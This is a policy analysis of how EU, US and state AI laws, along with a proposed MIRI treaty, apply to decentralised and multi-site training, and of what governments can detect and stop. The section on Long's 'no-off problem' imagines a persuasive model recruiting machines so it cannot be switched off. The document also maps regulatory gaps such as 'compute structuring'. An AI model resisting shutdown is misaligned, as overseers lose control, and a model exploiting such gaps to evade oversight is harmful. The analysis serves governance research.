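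Rules based on FLOP may be slightly stricter for decentralised training than for centralised training. If Epoch AI's rough estimate of the penalty for using 10,000 nodes is right, a network that used 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model only about as good as one trained centrally with 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The AI Act lets a provider argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, but the provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

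### Counting the work of outside contributors

For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to changes in the parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, developers must also count the computing they used to generate private training examples, even examples they discarded.

This distinction matters for a run like INTELLECT-2, in which outsiders' computers did about four-fifths of the computing by generating attempted solutions to problems. The narrower count would probably exclude this work, because a separate cluster updated the parameters, but the cumulative count would probably include it.

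The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data that anyone can access. Suppose a network uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, divided as INTELLECT-2's was, and publishes every attempt. If it could exclude the computing used to generate those attempts, its total would fall to about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission might reject this exclusion. It made the exception because developers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic data from other public data, whereas this network's developers would know exactly where its attempts came from.

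### The American definition of a cluster

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, setting reporting rules for both AI models and computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained the model mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

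The order told the Commerce Department to define a large cluster. Until it did so, the definition had three conditions:

- The machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", so two machines could be linked through others.
- Together they had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

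The European Commission uses a speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 chip. At that speed, a cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. The chip is roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would halve the number of chips needed, and the order didn't specify which speed to use.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule. It would have required quarterly reports covering that quarter's activities and plans for the following six months (Federal Register, 2024). Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the cluster thresholds as a network speed of 300 Gbps and, again, 10²⁰ operations per second. It doesn't mention any requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre. If speed and capacity were the only conditions, two sites with a fast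 enough link could have counted as one cluster.

The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A later order in the Federal Register (2025) told officials to review every action taken under the revoked order. The revoked order's definition therefore no longer applies, but it shows what can go wrong when a rule describes a particular arrangement of machines.

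### One run in two buildings

Suppose that a company has 60,000 H100s at each of two distant sites and trains one model on all of them for 30 days. The European Commission gives a formula for estimating the total:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

If the chips achieve half their peak speed, the calculation is:

120,000 × 2.59 million × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶

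| | First site | Second site | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP spent on the model | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Maximum operations per second | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

The run is about 15 times the EU's threshold. It also exceeds California's, although neither site's share does. Under Executive Order 14110, the company would have had to report the model. But it could have argued that it had no cluster to report, because the sites were separate data centres and neither reached 10²⁰ operations per second. The government would have learned about the training, but not necessarily where all the hardware was.

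The gap was wider for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The order called for regulations requiring a cloud company to report when a foreign customer trained a model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The temporary definition in the Federal Register required both 10²⁶ operations and training on a cluster that met the three conditions. A foreign customer who rented the two sites in this example could have exceeded the FLOP threshold without the cloud company having to report it.

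Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. If they were H100s, the whole system was close to the 10²⁰ limit, while each building was probably well below it. Whether such a system must be reported could therefore depend on what counts as a "datacenter". The order's reporting section doesn't specify whether neighbouring buildings on one campus count as a single data centre.

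Removing the single-site condition would solve only part of the problem. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test connected learners in four American regions at 2 to 5 Gbps, far below the order's 100 Gbps and the proposed rule's 300 Gbps. A company could use a similar method to join two sites that were each below the capacity limit, over a link too slow for them to count as one cluster.

A permissionless network fits such a definition even less well. Each Covenant-72B participant needed only a tiny fraction of the hardware in the definition, and nobody possessed all the machines, so probably nobody would have had a cluster to report. The order's FLOP rule could still have applied to a much larger run of the same kind. If the model had been trained mainly on biological sequences, the rule would have covered a run that used only as much computing as Covenant-72B.

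### Covenant-72B under the AI Act

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach that threshold in the same time, the run would have needed an average of about 350 contributors per round with similar hardware, instead of 17.

The AI Act also has duties for less powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission normally puts a model in this category if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Covenant-72B exceeds that figure almost fivefold, and some other decentralised runs also come close to it or exceed it:

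| Model | Training FLOP | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | No |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | No |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes |

The figure is only a guide. A model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks counts even if it falls below the figure, and one above it is exempt if it can't. The developer of Consilience could cite the model's poor MMLU score to argue for an exemption, but the case for exempting Covenant-72B would be much weaker.

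The Commission accepts estimates of the total with an error of up to 30 per cent. The validator rejected some participants' pseudo-gradients, and the guidelines don't specify whether to include the computing spent on them. If the 1.1 trillion tokens cover only accepted work, adding the rejected submissions in proportion would raise the total to about 6.9 × 10²³, which would leave Covenant-72B in the same category.

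These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, before Covenant AI announced the finished model. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Who would be the provider

The AI Act puts these duties on the "provider", meaning a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Supplying a model for free or uploading it to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, but only as part of a commercial activity. A provider outside the EU has the same duties.

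The provider is usually easy to identify in multi-data-centre training. OpenAI developed GPT-4.5 and released it under its own name, so OpenAI is the provider, even though Microsoft supplied the computers. Spreading the run over more sites or renting from more cloud companies wouldn't change that.

Permissionless training separates jobs that one company would normally do. For a run like Covenant-72B, there are at least four candidates:

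| Candidate | Contribution | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the protocol | Write the software and rules | Not the provider merely for writing software |
| Operator of the validator | Chooses which work enters the model | Possibly the provider if it also coordinates the project |
| Participants | Supply computing and pseudo-gradients | Unlikely to be providers individually |
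| Publisher of the model | Releases it under its own name | Usually the strongest candidate if it also had the model developed |

These are inferences from the general definition, because the European Commission doesn't discuss permissionless training. Its closest example is a model that different people or organisations develop for a collaborative or consortium. The provider of such a model is usually the coordinator, but it might be the group itself, and the Commission would decide case by case.

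Covenant AI fits the description of a coordinator well, even though it claimed that anyone could join, because it managed the run and announced the finished model. It probably remains responsible for Covenant-72B after leaving the Bittensor blockchain, because a provider's duties relate to the model, not to control of the network that trained it.

The answer would be less clear if several independent groups did these jobs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that responsibility within a consortium can depend on the members' contracts. Strangers in a permissionless run may have no contracts with one another, and membership can change every round. If the network were the provider, somebody would still have to write the documents, answer the Commission and pay any fine. The guidelines don't explain how a group with no legal identity would do this.

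If a future network gave every participant a full copy of the model but had no official publisher, one participant might upload the finished parameters under their own name. That person would have placed the model on the market but developed only part of it. A volunteer might also argue that the upload was not a commercial activity, and it is unclear from the guidelines how the commercial-activity condition applies to a network that pays contributors in tokens.

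Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network could have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Existing runs, however, have had coordinators whom a regulator could contact.

### The open-source exemption

A provider of an open-source model has fewer duties unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, the provider must use a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model, and must publish the model's parameters and information about its design and use. A qualifying provider doesn't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If the provider is outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there.

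The exemption doesn't apply if the provider makes money by charging for access. The European Commission's examples of this involve users paying or providing personal data, so paying people to train the model probably wouldn't end the exemption. Under Pluralis's proposal, by contrast, people would have to go through the network and pay to use the model, so the full set of duties would probably apply once the model qualified as general-purpose.

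Even an open-source provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Both requirements could be difficult to meet in a network like Covenant-72B's. Gauntlet left participants free to train on extra text, so a coordinator might unknowingly publish an incomplete summary. The guidelines don't specify how much a coordinator must find out about the data participants used on their own machines.

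A network could try to avoid the Act by forbidding use of its model in the EU. The Commission accepts this if the exclusion is clear. A company that nevertheless built the model into a product for the EU market would become the provider. But the exclusion would restrict who could use the model, so the network probably couldn't also claim that its licence was fully open.

The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers' duties include protecting the parameters from theft, but a method like Covenant AI's gives every participant a complete copy. A permissionless run above 10²⁵ FLOP would clearly be within the Act's scope if its provider placed the model on the EU market. The provider might be unable to comply without limiting who could join or how much of the model each participant could hold.

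### Models that pass from owner to owner

The EU has a separate test for people who modify a model that somebody else has released, and it may apply when participants compete to improve a model in turn, as in Teutonic. The European Commission generally treats people who modify a model as new providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

Suppose that a model starts with 10²⁴ FLOP and that each new owner adds 30 per cent to the total so far. After nine modifications, the total is:

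10²⁴ × 1.3⁹ ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁵

The model has passed the systemic-risk threshold, but no single modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the previous version. If the test is applied literally, none of the nine people would count as a new provider.

The Commission has at least two ways to avoid this result. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a smaller modification is important enough to make the person responsible a new provider. If one organisation ran the competition and paid the winners, the Commission could also decide that the winners were working on that organisation's behalf. All the modifications would then belong to one model with one provider. That argument would be much weaker for people who downloaded an open model, improved it and released it again.

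### Who counts as a developer in California and New York

The definition in California's SB 53 covers anyone who "initiated" training as well as anyone who trained the model, so an organiser could qualify before the run finished. Each participant also arguably helped to train the model. However, the definition also requires the developer to have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations for the model. A participant who supplied a twentieth of a run just over the threshold would have used about 5 × 10²⁴ operations and would probably not qualify.

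The organiser is harder to classify. If it owned none of the computers, it might argue that it hadn't used 10²⁶ operations either. A court would have to decide whether an organiser "uses" the machines of strangers it recruits and pays. Even if the court decided that it does, a small company or non-profit would avoid the duties that apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, however large its network became.

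The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers according to how much they had spent on computing, and had no specific rule for adding up the costs of independent volunteers. It was therefore also unclear whether the bill would have covered a thousand participants who together spent more than $100 million but each spent only a small part of it.

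## What governments can see and stop

A government can enforce these laws only if it knows that a training run is happening and can reach someone able to stop it. Most proposals for this rely on hardware, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains why. Computing power is detectable, because a large run needs buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can stop particular buyers from getting advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, because regulators can express limits in FLOP.

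### Why monitoring depends on large sites

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposal from MIRI. Only ASML makes the machines that print these chips' finest features. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory, but they would have to find the ones already sold.

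Large sites are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues say that a data centre with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are less confident about smaller sites. Finding those would take domestic legal powers, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

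Even a known site may be used for something other than training. Electricity meters can't distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that also monitors network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator wasn't trying to disguise it. A government would usually have to ask the operator what the machines were doing, and send inspectors if it doubted the answer.

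### What linked company sites leave visible

Multi-data-centre training hides very little of this. Even the smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would have around 110,000 GPUs, each more powerful than an H100, so every site would exceed the size that Scher and colleagues consider hard to hide.

Heim and Pilz, the researchers interviewed by Transformer, think fears about this kind of training are overstated. Because so few companies own enough hardware, governments could track their chip purchases wherever they installed the chips. Cloud companies could also share information so that a customer couldn't avoid notice by renting from several of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which each cloud company would total each customer's chip use and raise a warning when it reached set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking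 at the customer's data or code.

Transformer also argues that anyone secretly linking many small sites would need new fibre, and that the construction would be easy to notice. This argument has become weaker because companies can use dark fibre already in the ground, and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test needed only 2 to 5 Gbps between regions. The article also warns that reinforcement learning, which requires less communication, might remove the need for both large sites and new fibre. The point about ownership doesn't depend on fibre, so it remains a good reason not to treat linked company sites as an emergency.

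A government can also stop the company easily by ordering its managers to end the training run, since that order would cover every site at once. Cutting the power to one building might only slow the run, because under a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, training continues when a site drops out. If some of the sites were abroad, a government could still act against a company based in its own country.

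### What a permissionless run reveals

A permissionless run is easy to discover because it has to attract strangers. Covenant AI published progress reports while it was training Covenant-72B, and participants registered on a public blockchain. A government agency with suitable hardware could have joined the run and received a full copy of the model.

Finding the machines is much harder. The blockchain lists network identities, which needn't correspond to named people, and the participants can be in any country. Since the smallest contribution to Covenant-72B would have fitted in one server, a search for unusually large buildings or power bills would miss most participants. Epoch AI similarly distinguishes hardware in large or fibre-linked data centres, which governments can track fairly easily, from thousands of computers on the ordinary internet.

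The law may not make clear who is responsible for a decentralised training run. Even if a regulator can contact the coordinator, the coordinator may not know who the participants are or have any power over their machines. The coordinator can stop accepting their work, but can't make them delete the model or prevent them from continuing with a new coordinator.

### Long's no-off problem

In 2024, Long called an extreme form of this difficulty the "No-Off Problem". Staff can cut the power to a data centre, but a model in a decentralised network can keep running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it.

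Long imagines a model that can influence people, either because someone designed it to or because attempts to make it safe have failed. It could persuade more people to contribute machines. To stop it, all participants would have to withdraw within a short time. Those who earned money from the model would have to give up that income, and newcomers would have to decline to replace them.

Better security could make a decentralised training run harder to stop. If a network checked only some of its participants' work, outsiders who thought the run was dangerous could spend a lot of money on spoiling it with bad contributions. This emergency measure would fail if the network could check all the work with little extra computation. Long suggests that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option left.

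Actual runs have kept central points where a government could intervene:

| Run | Where a government could have intervened | What participants would still have had |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect's private network | Full copies of the model |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect's trusted cluster | Recent copies of the model |
| Covenant-72B | The leading validator and the cloud storage | Full copies of the model |
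| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis's admission program and its own nodes | Separate pieces of the model |

Shutting down any of these central points would at least have interrupted the run, so none of the four runs had a no-off problem during training. Covenant-72B's participants might have been able to choose a new validator and continue, but they never had to.

Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor in April 2026 gives some idea of how a network might respond to losing a coordinator. The subnet survived the loss of the company, but it did so because Steeves relaunched it, so it still depended on someone in charge. If Dare was right about Steeves's control, a government would have an obvious person to approach. Steeves predicted that the split would produce the first Bittensor subnets to "run headless", as The Block reported, and announced a plan to tie ownership of a subnet to its team's long-term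 commitment.

### Stopping a model after training

An order to stop training wouldn't solve the problem shown in the last column of the table. Covenant-72B is public, and nobody can recall every copy. The same is true of an open model that a company trains in one building, so decentralised training isn't the only cause.

Kryś and colleagues argue that open models still leave governments some control. Running a powerful model for large numbers of people takes specialised chips, usually in large clusters that most people can't afford, and a government can find those clusters. If a peer-to-peer network could run models as well as train them, governments might have no such place to intervene. *Beyond Training* (2026), which considers how to govern the running of AI models, warns that many small deployments could together rival a large one even if each is too small to detect. It recommends controlling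 the chips as a fallback.

Chips that measured their own use, or stopped working without a valid licence, would be useful to governments regardless of who owned them. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features. Enough of the new chips would then take about another four years to come into use.

Long prefers a design in which no participant could extract the whole model and run it alone. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended to make this possible. Such a model would stop working if every copy of one part went offline, but keeping many copies of each part could prevent this, so the model would not necessarily be easy to switch off.

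### Arguments for decentralisation

Supporters of decentralised training object to the same concentration of hardware that makes monitoring possible. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) acknowledges that governments can regulate computing power partly because so few companies supply it. It presents decentralised training as a way for smaller groups to get past that bottleneck and build their own capable models.

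In Long's example, most students learn from AI tutors built on a few companies' models, and those companies influence what the students think about politics and economics, including whether it is bad for a few companies to control a market. Decentralised training would let smaller countries contribute computing power and have a say in a model's design without building enormous data centres. Long also expects cooperation to reduce the pressure on companies to release models before their rivals do. He calls the no-off problem the most significant long-term risk of his proposal, but concludes that decentralisation would reduce the risks of advanced AI overall.

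Long is the founder and chief executive of Pluralis, according to Fortune, so he has a financial interest in this conclusion. His argument about competition is also open to doubt, because networks might compete with one another for contributors and would still face competition from large companies. Long accepts that participants with more computing power would have more influence. Covenant-72B spread power more widely than a single company would have, but only among people who could afford the hardware.

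Long also argues that everyone could see how a decentralised model had been trained, and on what text, which would make it harder to hide harmful behaviour in the model. But Covenant-72B's participants could train on extra text of their own, so nobody had a complete record of the data. A public training plan is useful, but a network has to check that participants follow it.

Kryś and colleagues see a different benefit, which is the use of private data. People and companies hold conversations, car sensor readings and security-camera recordings that they don't want to hand to an AI developer. In a decentralised run, they could train on these data without sending them anywhere. This would be an advantage over ordinary training, but it conflicts with Long's point about transparency, because other people can't easily inspect what the model has learned from if the data never leave their owners'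 machines.

Kryś and colleagues recommend asking how much decentralisation adds to existing risk, and take no position on whether it is good or bad overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the best ones and defences improve in the meantime.

### Export controls

Low-communication training lets developers use scattered chips, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips they need. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt any useful technique a decentralised project invents. By mid-2025, the best-known startups working on decentralised AI had raised about $145 million in total. That is roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the server costs for its 10-gigawatt run.

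For the same reason, Kryś and colleagues think export controls remain relevant. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kryś and colleagues suggest paying more attention to the networking equipment inside servers and to the speed of a chip's memory, because both affect how useful the chip is for large-scale training.

Export controls limit how many chips can enter a country, regardless of whether the buyer is a large company, a developer working in secret or someone who wants to join an open network. Some buyers have evaded them by importing chips through other countries. The controls don't affect participants in countries that can buy chips freely, and they can't stop anyone from downloading a finished open model. They are better at slowing a country's AI industry than at stopping a particular training run.

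### MIRI's proposed treaty

Scher and colleagues propose much stricter rules because they believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. The draft treaty sets these limits:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
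| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run in writing. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, below the amount of computing that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model.

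Countries would also have to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared, monitored site. A cluster would be covered if it had more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips would count as one cluster if any of the following were true:

- They were in the same place.
- The connections between their servers carried more than 25 Gbps in total.
- They were networked to work on the same task.

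The last condition closes the gap in Executive Order 14110's definition because, under the treaty, chips on different continents could belong to one cluster even if the connection between them is slow.

Pluralis-8B, INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B would all have needed approval, because each used more than 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B would also have broken the rule on clusters. Even its smallest participant, with eight B200s, had about 1,440 gigabytes of memory, which is above the treaty's limit of 1,280, so it would have had to be in a declared site. A home GPU is far below the limit, but a few hundred training one model would together exceed it. Since inspectors could hardly monitor hundreds of homes, the treaty would in effect ban large volunteer runs.

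Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt their plan. They also acknowledge that a government could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers to control its own people. They reply that a company that built a controllable superintelligence would hold far more dangerous power.

### How far regulation can reach

Epoch AI points out that if a government relies on finding large data centres, decentralised projects limit which models it can regulate. A law can set its threshold at any level, but if open networks can train models above it, the government needs another way to find and stop them.

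Covenant-72B used about half the computing that would trigger the treaty's ban. Epoch AI estimates that a network as large as Folding@home at its peak could exceed that limit 20 times over. For now, the coordinators of open networks are known, and the larger contributors use data-centre chips that governments could track. A network of home GPUs without a coordinator would be much harder to control, but nobody has built one on this scale.

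Better algorithms would make enforcement harder over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes about four years:

years = log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2

A model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would then take 10²², an amount the treaty would let anyone use without approval. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if training compute requirements kept falling, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers. Their treaty would therefore also ban some AI research.

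In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Milton Mueller argues that proposals of this kind either can't work or would require an extraordinary concentration of power. He sees AI as a general use of distributed computing, the worldwide system of connected computers, not a separate technology. To govern AI as a whole, a government would need authority over data, computing power, networks and software, which Mueller calls "total control of distributed computing". He recommends regulating particular uses of AI instead.

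*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls Mueller's argument the strongest sceptical position in the field. One answer is that governments don't need to control every computer while advanced training still takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. For example, MIRI's proposed treaty would leave ordinary laptops and phones unmonitored. But Scher and colleagues began with limits on chips and found that they also needed restrictions on research, which gives Mueller's argument some support.

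Under Mueller's alternative, a rule against using AI for fraud or discrimination can apply to any model, however its developer trained it. But a rule about uses would come too late for people who fear that a sufficiently powerful model could cause a catastrophe and want to prevent its creation.

### A single owner with hidden sites

Some training fits neither of the two main kinds. In Rahman's scenario, a single developer owns all the machines but places them at many small sites that it doesn't declare to the government. The developer would control the run just as Google controls its own.

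Kryś and colleagues call the general tactic "compute structuring". The name comes from financial structuring, in which people divide a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a bank's reporting rules. In compute structuring, a developer divides a training run so that each part stays below the threshold at which it would attract attention. The run uses the same total FLOP but is harder for a government to discover.

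Rahman concludes that advances in distributed training could help a developer evade rules that depend on finding large clusters, so governments need other ways to detect such runs. His paper recommends several:

- **Chip registers** record where chips are and who owns them. MIRI's treaty would require each country to update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.
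- **Whistleblower programmes** protect and reward people who report secret training. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for advanced AI research, so a hidden project would have to recruit from a fairly small group.
- **Forensic accounting** means examining financial records for signs of hidden activity. Investigators might look for chip purchases or electricity bills that a company's declared business can't explain.
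- **Memory and compute thresholds** require owners to declare a cluster if it exceeds a limit on either one. A memory limit matters because a site has to hold the model, or its share of it, in order to train it.

A company that conceals its ownership of a training run is difficult for governments to find, but once they find it, they can hold it responsible as easily as any other company. A run on an open network may be public knowledge, but nobody can order all its participants to stop. Measures that work well against one may therefore do little about the other.

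### Matching measures to arrangements

| Measure | Linked company sites | Concealed single owner | Permissionless network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for large buildings and high power use | Works well | Misses small sites | Misses most participants |
| Cloud records and customer checks | Work well for rented machines | Help if cloud companies share information | Help only with rented machines |
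| Chip register | Works well | Works well if few chips are missing from it | Covers data-centre chips better than home GPUs |
| Whistleblowers | Can expose false reports | Especially useful | Add little when the run is public |
| Forensic accounting | Can test a company's reports | Especially useful | Difficult when participants are anonymous |
| Order to the coordinator | Stops the run | Stops the run once the owner is known | Interrupts the run, but participants may continue |
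| Export controls | Limit chips by country | Limit chips by country | Limit chips by country |

These ratings assume that the government has authority over the people involved. An order from one country may have little effect on a developer or coordinator in another, which is why Scher and colleagues want a treaty as well as national laws.

Chip registers are the most widely useful of the new measures because they work however a developer arranges the machines. Registers covering only data-centre chips would still leave out many home GPUs. Extending them to every gaming computer would be expensive and intrusive, and hard to justify while home GPUs can train only models far behind the best. Kryś and colleagues instead support more research into how society could withstand the spread of powerful AI, which would be useful even if governments could not stop a particular run.
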